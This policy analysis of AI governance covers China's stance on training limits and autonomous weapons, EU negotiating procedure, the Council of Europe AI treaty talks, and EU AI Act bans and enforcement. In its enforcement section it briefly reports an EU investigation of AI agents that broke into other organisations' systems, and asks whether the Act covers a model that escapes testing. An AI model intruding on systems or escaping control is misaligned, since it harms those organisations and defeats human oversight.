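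**China does not want to be fixed in second place.** A freeze on training would make America's roughly five-to-one lead in computing power permanent. Letting both countries grow at the same rate would double the absolute gap between them by the time each had doubled its computing power, even though the rule might look fair. China would do much better under a single ceiling for everyone, set at or above the present American level.

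China's nuclear history suggests that it accepts limits on a technology only once it has the capabilities it needs. In 1963 it denounced the ban on atmospheric tests as a fraud by powers that wanted to keep their monopoly, and it tested its first bomb a year later. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power. In 1996 it signed the comprehensive test ban, about eight weeks after completing its last series of tests, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it. If China approaches AI the same way, it will probably resist an early cap on frontier training.

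### Which autonomous weapons are "unacceptable"?

In April 2018 Chinese diplomats in Geneva said that they wanted a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, and made clear that they meant a ban on use and not on development. China set out what it had in mind in a working paper of July 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. Unacceptable weapons have five characteristics:

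1. **Lethality.** The weapon carries enough of a charge, or has other means, to kill.
2. **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or has control during the entire process of carrying out the task.
3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate effect.** It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution.** It learns by interacting with its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

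The characteristics on the list must work in combination, because a ban based on lethality alone would cover rifles. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. A diplomat could still argue that the list is open, because the phrase "include but are not limited to" introduces it.

The ban covers only weapons that have all five characteristics, so it would not cover a cheap attack drone that has four of them. Once a soldier launches such a drone towards a stretch of front, nobody can control it or call it back, because its designers left out the radio to prevent jamming. It dives at the first warm, moving thing it detects, which could be a gunner, a medic or an animal. The drone is lethal, autonomous, impossible to stop and indiscriminate, but it lacks the fifth characteristic because the manufacturer fixed its software at the factory and it learns nothing in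 flight.

An army could also escape the criteria by adding a radio and an abort command to a drone that did learn. Or it could argue that a soldier launching the drone counted as human intervention. The criteria are weakest here, because an army can avoid them with cheap changes that leave the weapon about as dangerous.

The drone would not count as acceptable either. China's paper reserves that category for weapons that humans can suspend at any time and that comply with the laws of war, and the drone meets neither condition. Existing law already prohibits armies from using indiscriminate weapons like this one, so China's ban adds nothing in this case. The ban would matter only for a weapon that was indiscriminate, could not be stopped and also rewrote its own behaviour. Commanders are unlikely to want such a weapon because it could endanger their own troops.

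The paper is still of some use to a negotiator. China accepts in principle that some autonomous weapons should be illegal, which is more than the United States has offered. The third characteristic could also become a useful rule by itself. Requiring that a human be able to stop any autonomous weapon would make the drone without a radio illegal, and China has already named that ability as a condition of an acceptable weapon. Armies would object that an enemy can jam the link or fake the command to stop.

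### Rules at home and proposals abroad

China regulates its own AI companies much more firmly than it proposes to regulate anyone abroad.

| | Inside China | In China's international proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding rules, with penalties | Principles |
| Testing | Security assessment before companies offer many chatbots to the public | Testing by level of risk, with no authority to enforce it |
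| Political content | Companies must block it | Opposition to manipulating opinion and interfering in other states |
| High-risk work | Mandatory expert review | Risk assessment and shared information |
| Military use | Outside the civilian rules | Prudence and responsibility |

China has added domestic AI rules quickly. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law brought AI into national legislation from January 2026, and in April ten government departments told AI organisations to set up ethics committees, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. Government departments organise expert reviews of high-risk work, including systems that can influence public opinion, affect people's emotions or make autonomous decisions where safety is at stake.

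Much of China's AI regulation concerns what people can read. Rules from 2023 forbid public chatbots from producing material that incites the overthrow of the state, and a 2024 technical standard required models to refuse to answer at least 95% of a bank of forbidden questions. The 2023 rules do not cover models that a company or institute develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they would not apply to a laboratory that trained a very dangerous system for its own use.

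A state that joins a ban on certain uses of AI has to make its companies obey, and China has shown at home that it can do this quickly, without the legislative struggle an American president would face. It also introduced strict rules while its companies were catching up with American ones, which is some evidence against Trump's view that regulation makes a country lose the AI race. But outsiders have little way of knowing whether the Chinese state limits its own use of AI.

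### Is Beijing sincere?

According to one reading, China supports AI governance because it fears the same disasters as everyone else. The Communist Party has good reason to fear a technology it might not be able to control, because it insists on controlling so much. In September 2025 Chinese standards officials issued a revised safety framework that listed loss of control and AI help with biological and other weapons as risks. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment had argued a year earlier that concern about extreme risks was spreading quickly among Chinese scientists and policymakers. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence forum in Beijing in September 2026 that there was "a growing need" for cooperation.

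On the other reading, China promotes AI governance to slow the United States, which leads in AI, and to win allies. Limits on frontier AI would restrict the United States more than China, and calls for equal access embarrass Washington over its chip controls. Roytburg notes that talk of human control lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party. SESEC sees WAICO as the product of years of work on an alternative to existing governance arrangements, and asks whether it will lead to "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". China has also become less willing to endorse texts as they have become more specific. It endorsed a general call for responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023 but declined to endorse the more detailed documents in Seoul in 2024 and in Spain in 2026.

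Most of what China has done so far fits both readings. Suppose an observer begins with even odds, and thinks a sincere China would be 90% likely to propose a UN institution for AI and a purely tactical one 80% likely. After the proposal, the observer should put the chance of sincerity at 53%, hardly more than before. If an action is 40% likely from a sincere government and 5% likely from a tactical one, the chance rises to 89%. The useful evidence is in actions that would cost a tactical government something:

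- China stops a leading company from releasing an open model because it failed a test for help with biological weapons, and does so without asking for a concession in return.
- It uses the new channel with Washington to report a serious incident in a Chinese laboratory before anyone else finds out.
- It extends its safety rules to models that companies and state institutes keep for internal use.
- It publishes a safety test in enough detail for American researchers to repeat it on their own models.
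- It keeps asking for limits after Chinese models have drawn level.

The last would be the most convincing but would come too late to help with a treaty now. Testing has made a small start. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. Contrary evidence would include China refusing to discuss any limit that also restricted Chinese laboratories, or losing interest in safety once Washington relaxed the chip controls.

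Both motives are probably present. Officials who fear a runaway AI may also enjoy making Washington look reckless, and some people in the government care much more about one than the other. American policy also reflects mixed motives. Sincerity matters less when both sides can check compliance, because a China that signed only to slow the United States would still have to slow down too. Without such checks, even a sincere government might cheat out of fear that the other side was cheating.

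### The terms of a possible agreement

Beijing's likely answers overlap with Washington's on several narrow subjects, but the two governments attach different conditions.

| Subject | Probable Chinese answer | Likely condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons | Yes | No outside access to its command systems |
| AI help with biological weapons | Yes, especially against terrorists | No special burden on open models |
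| Notification of serious AI incidents | Yes, in principle | Equal treatment, and no use of reports to justify sanctions |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes to a narrow ban | Weapons that a human can stop remain legal |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | No, or only in general terms | Each state interprets the rule for itself |
| Large training runs | Not a freeze, perhaps a common ceiling | Relief from chip controls |

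A ban on AI help with biological weapons looks the most promising. China already called for joint work against terrorists' misuse of AI in its 2023 Initiative, and Bessent has said that the new talks could cover the spread of biological and cyber capabilities to non-state groups. Neither state has to discuss its own laboratories if the talks focus on terrorists. The hard part will be agreeing on rules for open models. China might accept a requirement to test these models before release and withhold any that fail, provided the same test applied to closed American models. It would almost certainly refuse a rule that only companies keeping their models on their own servers could meet.

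A limit on frontier training would need a much larger bargain. The United States wants to keep its lead and China wants a chance to catch up, so neither a freeze nor an immediate common ceiling at the present American level would suit both. A somewhat higher ceiling might, because the United States could keep advancing for a while and China could eventually reach the same level. China would also want enough computing power to get there, so the bargain would have to include American chip controls.

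Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The easiest step for them there would be to write down what they agreed in Shenzhen and specify whether it covers every military decision or only major operations.

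## The European Union as a negotiator

The European Union needs more time to reach an agreement on AI than Trump and Xi, who can agree on a sentence about it in a single meeting. One reason is that the EU's 27 member states have to settle who will negotiate before talks can start. But the EU has already negotiated over a binding AI treaty, in talks that included the United States.

### Who speaks for Europe

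The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiates treaties on subjects where the EU has made law. It first needs a mandate from the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states sit. The European Parliament has to consent before the Council can conclude the treaty. On most market questions the Council needs only a qualified majority, usually 15 states with 65% of the EU's population, so a single government cannot block a treaty.

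If a treaty might affect the EU's common rules or alter their scope, the EU alone has the power to conclude it. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, created common rules for much of civilian AI in 2024, so this would now apply to most treaties on civilian AI.

Defence and national security stay with the member states, and a common EU foreign policy requires unanimity. Hungary has repeatedly used its veto to hold up decisions on Ukraine.

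The Commission would therefore do most of the negotiating on a ban on selling models that help people make biological weapons. National governments would negotiate a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, above all France, the only member with such weapons. Austria, Ireland and Malta have joined a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, so the 27 members would struggle to agree on anything that went much beyond France's existing promise of human control.

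The EU and every member state would probably have to ratify a treaty that contained both bans. The EU's trade agreement with Canada needed the same ratification. The Belgian region of Wallonia held it up before the EU signed it in 2016, and nine years later several national parliaments had still not approved it. European negotiators therefore have a procedural reason to prefer several narrow treaties to one broad one.

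### What the EU wants and fears

The EU would like other countries to adopt rules like its own. Hoxtell (2025) reports in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the EU wanted to write the AI Act's approach into the Council of Europe's AI treaty when negotiating the text. European companies have to obey the Act anyway, so a treaty modelled on it would mostly burden their competitors. The EU also acts from conviction, since protecting privacy and other rights has strong support in the European Parliament.

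The EU also wants to catch up with the United States and China. Those two countries hold roughly 90% of top AI supercomputing power, and the EU shares the remainder with the rest of the world. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres. A freeze on training would make that plan pointless. Europe's best-known developer, the French company Mistral, releases many of its models openly, so France has some of the same reasons as China to oppose a safety rule that only closed models can meet.

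European governments are rearming too, because of Russia's war in Ukraine and their doubts about American protection. They will be reluctant to give up military AI while they are learning from Ukraine how much drones matter.

Dependence on the United States limits what the EU can do as a negotiator. American companies supply about 70% of the European cloud market and nearly all the advanced AI chips, and most EU members rely on American forces for their defence. In August 2025 the EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports and said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Four days later, Trump threatened further tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

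In the earlier example of a race between two states, the follower gained more from a ban than the leader did. The EU is a follower, so it should favour limits. But the example left out what a leader can do to a follower that depends on it. If the EU pressed for a treaty that Washington strongly opposed, it could lose access to the hardware it needs to catch up.

### European positions since mid-2025

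In the autumn of 2026, Germany signed the call for mandatory testing of frontier models and France organised the Paris Call, but neither text contains a ban.

In November 2025 Emmanuel Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who lead the EU's two largest members, called for a one-year delay to the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. The Commission proposed a delay the next day. Those rules mostly concern things like recruitment software, so delaying them does not quite contradict support for controls on the most capable models. It does suggest that both leaders find it easier to support controls on those models, which are mainly American and Chinese, than on the AI that their own companies sell.

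Smaller members without a frontier developer or a large arms industry have less to lose from strict rules. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding obligations for general-purpose models in the AI Act, partly to protect Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. On weapons, Austria has campaigned for a binding treaty, while France and Germany have been more cautious. But a member's size does not reliably predict its position on civilian AI. When governments had to choose between a strict treaty and one that many states would join, Estonia, Ireland and the Czech Republic sided with France and Germany.

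### Negotiating the Framework Convention, 2022 to 2024

They faced that choice at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU but includes all its members. The Council's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the fullest evidence of how the EU negotiates a binding AI text. Much of what outsiders know about the talks comes from Hoxtell's study, which draws on seven anonymous interviews, mostly with participants.

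The Commission and the United States dominated the talks, although the United States was an observer without a vote. China, India and Russia were absent. The committee first met in April 2022, but Commission officials slowed its work until they had a mandate that November. The AI Act was unfinished, and they did not want the treaty to contradict it. Serious bargaining began in the spring of 2023. Governments then excluded campaigners and companies from the drafting group, partly to stop leaks, although the Commission had at first wanted to include them.

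#### Private companies

The Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default and to let governments opt out. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted companies left out unless a government opted in. The Biden administration could give orders to federal agencies and their contractors, but it could not promise laws that Congress had not passed.

Many EU members, including France and Germany, cared more about attracting signatories than about a strict text. They could accept a weaker one because the AI Act would bind companies in Europe whatever the treaty contained.

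Under Article 3 of the final text (Council of Europe, 2024), each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's rules to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which option it chooses, and may change its declaration at any time.

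This wording meant that Washington did not have to openly exempt its companies from a human rights treaty. The Commission got the compulsory declaration, so each government would at least have to state its choice publicly. Three parties or signatories have done so, according to the entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The EU and Norway will apply the treaty's rules to companies, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

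#### National security

The United States asked for a stricter treaty on national security than the Commission did. Its officials wanted the treaty to cover security agencies, reasoning that a government like China's would then have to accept limits on its own agencies or stay out. The Commission wanted security agencies excluded. Member states had insisted on the same exclusion in the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to discuss anything else, and the United States eventually gave way.

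The wording of the national security exemption also became looser during the talks. Three of the four options in a December 2023 draft (Council of Europe (2023)) covered only "essential" security interests, and only "if" the state respected international law, including human rights law. In the final text, a party need not apply the treaty to anything "related to the protection of its national security interests", with "the understanding" that it respects that law. A security service that violated human rights would have lost the exemption under the earlier wording, but its government can argue under the final text that the exemption still applies.

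Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption" and notes that it covers private companies doing security work as well as state agencies. The treaty excludes national defence altogether, as the Council of Europe's founding statute requires.

#### Outright bans

Campaign groups such as Access Now wanted the treaty to prohibit unacceptable uses of AI explicitly. The December draft did not list prohibited uses, but a clause in brackets, meaning it was not yet agreed, would have required each party to set up "mechanisms for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses. The final Article 16 requires a party only to "assess the need" for a ban, and only for uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that considered banning facial recognition in the street and decided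 against it would therefore still comply.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had asked for the treaty to provide for bans and have a narrower security exemption, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

The treaty also excludes most research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. A laboratory that automated its own research, or trained a dangerous model without releasing it, would therefore face few obligations.

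#### Why the weaker wording won

The United States signed on 5 September 2024, the day the treaty opened for signature. By then it had obtained general principles instead of detailed rules, and the freedom to choose how to deal with companies, but it had conceded the point on security agencies.

Each side prevailed on the points it lacked the authority at home to concede. American negotiators could not commit Congress to regulate companies, and the Commission could not commit member states' intelligence services. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator who plainly cannot concede a point is in a strong position, because the other side must accept it or go without a deal. Here the treaty was weak because each side's constraint removed something from it. Talks on a global ban would involve more governments with more such constraints.

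### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty had 21 signatories by June 2026, including the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel, Switzerland and Ukraine, but by late October only the EU had ratified it. The European Parliament consented in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May.

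The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU joined alone on behalf of its member states, so 27 countries count as one ratification. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the required three. The treaty would take effect a little over three months after four more signatories ratify it. One of Hoxtell's interviewees thought the United States was highly unlikely to be among them under Trump.

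In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), ministers set the aim of obtaining 27 votes for the EU in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the treaty. If every current signatory ratified, the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes, a majority. Other governments therefore have reason to object, and any of them could block the plan because the parties must adopt the voting rules by consensus. If the EU does not get the 27 votes, the ministers want the Commission to propose that member states join individually.

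Under the same decision, the Commission must not discuss national security in the Conference. The decision also leaves open who would negotiate any future AI agreement, so the Europeans might first have to agree among themselves on who would negotiate a global treaty.

### Was it worth signing?

Critics argue that governments removed the treaty's substance to gain signatures. Campaigners told the negotiators that most risks to human rights come from AI that companies design and use, and that security services are responsible for many of the rest. The treaty lets governments decide how far to regulate companies and exempts the security services. It has no inspectors, and a party can leave at about three months' notice. If the concessions were meant to bring in the United States, they have so far secured only its signature, given under a president who has since left office.

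The treaty's defenders see it as a foundation that other states can build on. Parties must report on what they have done, set up independent oversight at home and give people a way to complain. The treaty is a framework, so the parties can add protocols on particular subjects. Hoxtell compares it to the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which spread well beyond Europe over two decades. The ozone treaties are an even better precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on any gas, and the Montreal Protocol added limits two years later.

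The critics are right that the present text would not stop any government from doing anything it was determined to do. The defenders' case depends on what the parties add, and there are two obstacles. First, no protocol can deal with military AI, because the organisation's statute rules it out. Second, although the treaty is open in principle to the whole world, a state that did not help to write it can join only if every existing party agrees to invite it. China would therefore need the consent of all the parties, including the EU. This may suit a group of democracies, but a ban on dangerous frontier systems would achieve little without China.

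### What the EU could do next

The EU could use the Framework Convention to develop stricter rules among willing states. As the first to ratify, it will have a large say in how parties report and who may attend. Hoxtell notes that demanding reporting requirements would make the treaty more effective but could deter governments that have not yet ratified it.

The EU could also form a coalition of middle powers, rich and technically able countries that cannot match the United States or China. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a think-tank report that had support or input from members including Amazon and Microsoft, recommends this over trying to become a third AI empire. It suggests partners including the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Singapore. CERRE observes that such countries prefer non-binding rules, and the first three sided with Washington against the Commission on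 private companies. Such a coalition could probably agree on shared safety tests well before a ban.

The middle powers have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Japan makes many of the specialised chemicals, and South Korea makes most of the memory. In theory they could supply only countries that accepted limits on frontier AI. But the United States would surely retaliate, and it could block ASML's sales itself because the machines contain American parts, including light sources made in San Diego. A threat to withhold supplies is more believable against China, which already cannot buy the best machines.

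More modestly, the EU could wait for Washington and Beijing to agree on something narrow, then sign it and bring others along. It would have little influence over the content, but it would avoid a fight with Washington and could help turn a two-country understanding into a wider rule. Just before Xi's visit in September, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* advised low expectations of the two powers' talks but argued that they could prepare the way for more serious coordination. It would be risky for the EU to rely on those talks alone.

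### Europe's probable terms

The EU would almost certainly insist that any treaty the Commission negotiated exclude national security and, like the Framework Convention, let EU members keep applying EU law among themselves. It would also want votes in proportion to its membership. It has shown it will accept weaker wording to bring in more states, at least where its own law already protects people in Europe.

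| Subject | Who would decide for Europe | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons | National governments, above all France | Yes to human control of the decision, with no outside access to French systems |
| AI help with biological weapons | Mainly the Commission and the Council | Yes, with required testing and some way for open models to comply |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | The Commission for civilian uses, governments for security | Yes, with security services exempt |
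| Autonomous weapons | National governments | Divided over how much to ban |
| Large training runs | Probably the Commission, under close supervision | No freeze, perhaps a ceiling well above Europe's present level |

Human rights language could be the hardest of these terms to reconcile with a global treaty. The EU would want it in a ban on surveillance, but China would resist it there. The EU would give up little by leaving most of it out of a ban on AI help with biological weapons.

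Timing is also a problem. For the Framework Convention, the Commission got its mandate seven months after the committee first met. The EU took 20 months to ratify the treaty after signing it, even though it planned to carry it out through existing laws.

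## What the EU AI Act shows about bans that differ between jurisdictions

The EU AI Act is the best evidence so far of what happens to AI bans when governments negotiate over them and then have to enforce them. Article 5 has prohibited eight practices since 2 February 2025, and an amending law added two more that apply from 2 December 2026. Some of the bans restrict governments as well as companies, and several cover practices that are legal elsewhere.

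### The ten banned practices

The table summarises the Act's current text, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy.

| Practice | When the ban applies | What stays legal under Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | A system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Persuasion without significant harm |
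| Exploiting vulnerability | A system takes advantage of age, disability or poverty, with the same kind of harm | The same |
| Social scoring | A score based on behaviour or personality leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated setting | Scores that stay within their own field, such as credit |
| Predicting crime | A system assesses whether someone will offend, solely from profiling or personality | Help for a human who already has objective facts |
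| Scraping faces | A system builds a recognition database from untargeted images online or on CCTV | Targeted collection |
| Emotion recognition | A system infers emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety purposes, and every other setting |
| Biometric categorisation | A system infers race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality from a person's body | Labelling lawfully acquired data, and some police work |
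| Live facial recognition | Police use it in public places | Three purposes, with authorisation |
| Sexual images without consent | A system makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person | Systems with adequate safeguards |
| Child sexual abuse material | A system makes or alters it | Criminal investigations and safety testing |

Most of the bans in Article 5 apply only when several conditions are met. If a shopping chatbot lies to a customer to sell her a €30 subscription that she would otherwise have refused, the company has probably not broken Article 5, because €30 is probably not significant harm. It may well have broken consumer law. Similarly, a bank can refuse someone a loan because she has missed payments, but it would risk breaking Article 5 if it refused because her neighbours had complained about noise.

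A company that breaks a ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, and one with a turnover of €10 million up to €700,000. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so a police force that broke the ban on facial recognition might pay nothing.

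### Enforcement so far

Hardly anyone could enforce the bans for the first 18 months after they became law. The enforcement rules started only on 2 August 2026, and in May governments were still choosing the responsible authorities, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

Responsibility for enforcing the AI Act is now divided, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office oversees systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in the largest platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions, and national authorities oversee everything else.

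No authority seems to have fined anyone under Article 5 yet. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Act's first real test is an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over the AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. That case depends on the rules for general-purpose models. It also raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing, since the Act exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market.

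The newest bans, which cover "nudification" sites that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, have had a poor start. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten biggest sites were still online when the bans took effect. Austria had not named an authority to enforce the bans, according to its Green party (Grüne, 2026). The Commission sent questions to Apple, Google and Meta on the day the bans took effect, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

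It is too early to judge the ban fairly, but an earlier case is discouraging. Clearview AI, an American company, scraped billions of photographs to build a face-search tool, a practice Article 5 now forbids. Between 2022 and 2024, Dutch, French, Greek and Italian authorities fined it more than €90 million under data protection law. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and was not subject to its rules, and large fines have little effect on a company with no European assets to seize.

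### Police facial recognition in public places

Article 5 forbids police to use live facial recognition to identify people in public places, except for three purposes. They may use it to search for missing persons and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to try to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack; and to look for someone suspected of one of 16 listed crimes, from murder to environmental crime, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

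Suppose police want to scan faces at a railway station to find a man suspected of armed robbery. They have to go through these steps:

1. The national parliament must already have passed a law that allows such searches. Without one, the ban has no exceptions in that country.
2. The police assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency they can register it later.
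3. A judge or an independent authority authorises this particular search and limits its time, place and target. In an emergency the police can start first, but they must ask within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop and delete everything.
4. The police use the system only to confirm the identity of the man they are looking for. Nobody may take a decision that harms him legally on the strength of the match alone.
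5. The police report the search to two supervisory authorities.

These safeguards are serious, but they apply only to live searches, which the Act defines as searches without "significant delay". If the police record the crowd and search the footage the next day, the Act treats the system as high-risk and permits it on easier conditions. Those conditions were due to start in August 2026, but the amending law has postponed them to December 2027.

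A Hungarian law passed in March 2025, weeks after Article 5 took effect, shows why the definition of "live" matters. It made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, not one of the 16 listed crimes. Campaigners called the law a breach of Article 5, but a government can answer that its police compare still photographs after the event, so the identification is not live. No case under the AI Act is known to have followed.

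#### How the exceptions got in

The exceptions date from the Commission's first proposal in April 2021. It allowed much the same three purposes, but with a list of 32 types of crime and a three-year sentencing threshold. In December 2022 the member states' governments asked for broader exceptions for the police. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban with no exceptions.

Negotiators settled the matter in December 2023, after about three days of talks. The governments kept all three purposes, and Parliament got the shorter list of crimes, the higher threshold, the assessment of fundamental rights and the registration.

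Something similar happened to emotion recognition. Parliament wanted to ban its use by police, border guards, employers and schools, but the final text covers only employers and schools. In both cases, governments accepted rules on how their own agencies should behave, or limits on what others could do, but kept the tools their agencies wanted. Negotiators can expect the same with any treaty that bans state conduct.

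### The security exclusion

Article 2(3) excludes AI from the entire Act if it is sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies regardless of who sells or uses the AI, so it covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service as well as the service itself.

In the railway station example, police who use live facial recognition to look for a terrorist need a national law that allows it and a judge's approval, and they must report the use to two authorities. The Act requires none of this if the domestic intelligence service looks for the same man with the same cameras on grounds of national security. Other law still applies, including the European Convention on Human Rights and national legislation, but a government that wants to avoid Article 5 has a reason to give the search to its intelligence service.

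The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military AI. National governments added an exclusion for national security, and France pressed hardest for it, according to a January 2025 investigation by the journalists' network Investigate Europe, based on records of closed meetings of ambassadors. EU treaties already leave national security to the member states, but governments probably wanted the exclusion in writing because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2020, in cases about telephone and internet data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

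The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exclusion. The governments' 2022 version left it out. Because of it, the Act covers a system that an army lends to the police, at least for the police work. The limit works only if somebody finds out about the loan, and the Act gives its supervisors no right to inspect an intelligence service.

### Four practices in three legal systems

| Practice | European Union | United States | China |
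|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Banned for governments and companies if the score leads to unfair treatment: AI Act, Article 5(1)(c) | No federal ban. Texas forbids it to public bodies: Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026 | No ban. The state runs blacklists and credit records, and State Council guidance of 2020 asks for a legal basis for penalties |
| Facial recognition in public | Live police use banned with three exceptions: Article 5(1)(h) | No federal statute. Washington State generally requires a warrant for live use (law of 2020), and San Francisco bans city agencies from using it (2019) | Allowed for public security, with signs: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 26 |
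| Emotion recognition at work | Banned except for medical or safety reasons: Article 5(1)(f) | No general ban. Illinois requires written consent for scans of the face: Biometric Information Privacy Act | No specific ban. Biometric data needs a specific purpose and strict necessity: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 28 |
| Manipulative systems | Banned if they cause significant harm: Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Deceptive commercial practices are illegal: Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5. Texas bans AI that its makers intend to incite self-harm or crime | Algorithms must not induce addiction or excessive spending: recommendation rules of 2022, Article 8 |

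The three systems are closest on manipulation, where the victims are consumers and the offenders are mostly companies. China was also drafting rules on emotional manipulation by AI companions in December 2025, as the University of Turku notes. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* lists laws in California, New York and Texas among those that ban harmful uses or behaviours. Such laws came out of domestic worries about children and chatbots and did not require a treaty.

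The EU and China are furthest apart on what the state may do. Chinese law protects people much better from companies that collect their facial data than from the police. Contrary to the popular picture, China's social credit system has no single national score, and much of it concerns businesses and people who ignore court judgments. A ban on social scoring worded like the EU's might therefore not apply to a good part of it. The Chinese government could argue that a blacklist of debtors is proportionate, and a treaty without a court would have nobody to decide whether it was right.

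AI law in the United States varies by state, so a foreign negotiator cannot treat a ban in Texas as the American position. The federal government has tried to reduce this variation. The University of Turku reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, although the Senate had earlier voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on such laws.

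Washington State's facial recognition law has exceptions similar to the EU's. Police can use live recognition with a warrant, in an emergency, or with a court order to find a missing person. The state passed the law in March 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Legislators who want both privacy and effective policing seem to arrive at similar exceptions independently, so a treaty would probably contain them too.

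### What the 2026 law changed

The Commission proposed to amend the Act in November 2025, and the Parliament approved the result in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Morais Leitão (2026), a Portuguese law firm. The eight original bans survived. The main changes were to other parts of the Act:

- **Postponed.** The rules on high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or in 2028 for AI built into products, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from Slovenia's communications regulator. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027.
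- **Loosened.** Employers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI to a sufficient level, only to take measures that support such understanding. The law also narrows the definition of a safety component, which keeps some products out of the high-risk category.
- **Banned.** Nobody may sell or use AI in the EU to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

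The Commission had wanted to delay the high-risk rules until technical standards were ready. The Council and the Parliament rejected this and set fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

#### Why two new bans appeared

In May 2025, most member states at a Commission consultation saw no need to change the list of bans. As late as February 2026, Finland warned that adding bans would complicate and delay the amending law, according to comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But by then users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, had produced many sexualised images of real women and of children. The ban became law six months after the Commission opened an investigation of X in January under the Digital Services Act, which is described in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under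 the microscope* (2026).

*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, criticises legislators for adding the bans "in a very rushed way". They may have rushed, but the case suggests that a visible scandal with sympathetic victims can produce a ban faster than years of lists drawn up by experts. In the same consultation, one government suggested banning AI intended to develop or spread malware, and the Commission decided that existing law seemed to cover the risk.

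#### Who pressed for the delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause, and the French and German leaders took up the request in November. EDRi says the Commission relied heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry. Technical standards and national authorities were indeed late, which is the official explanation for the delay in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

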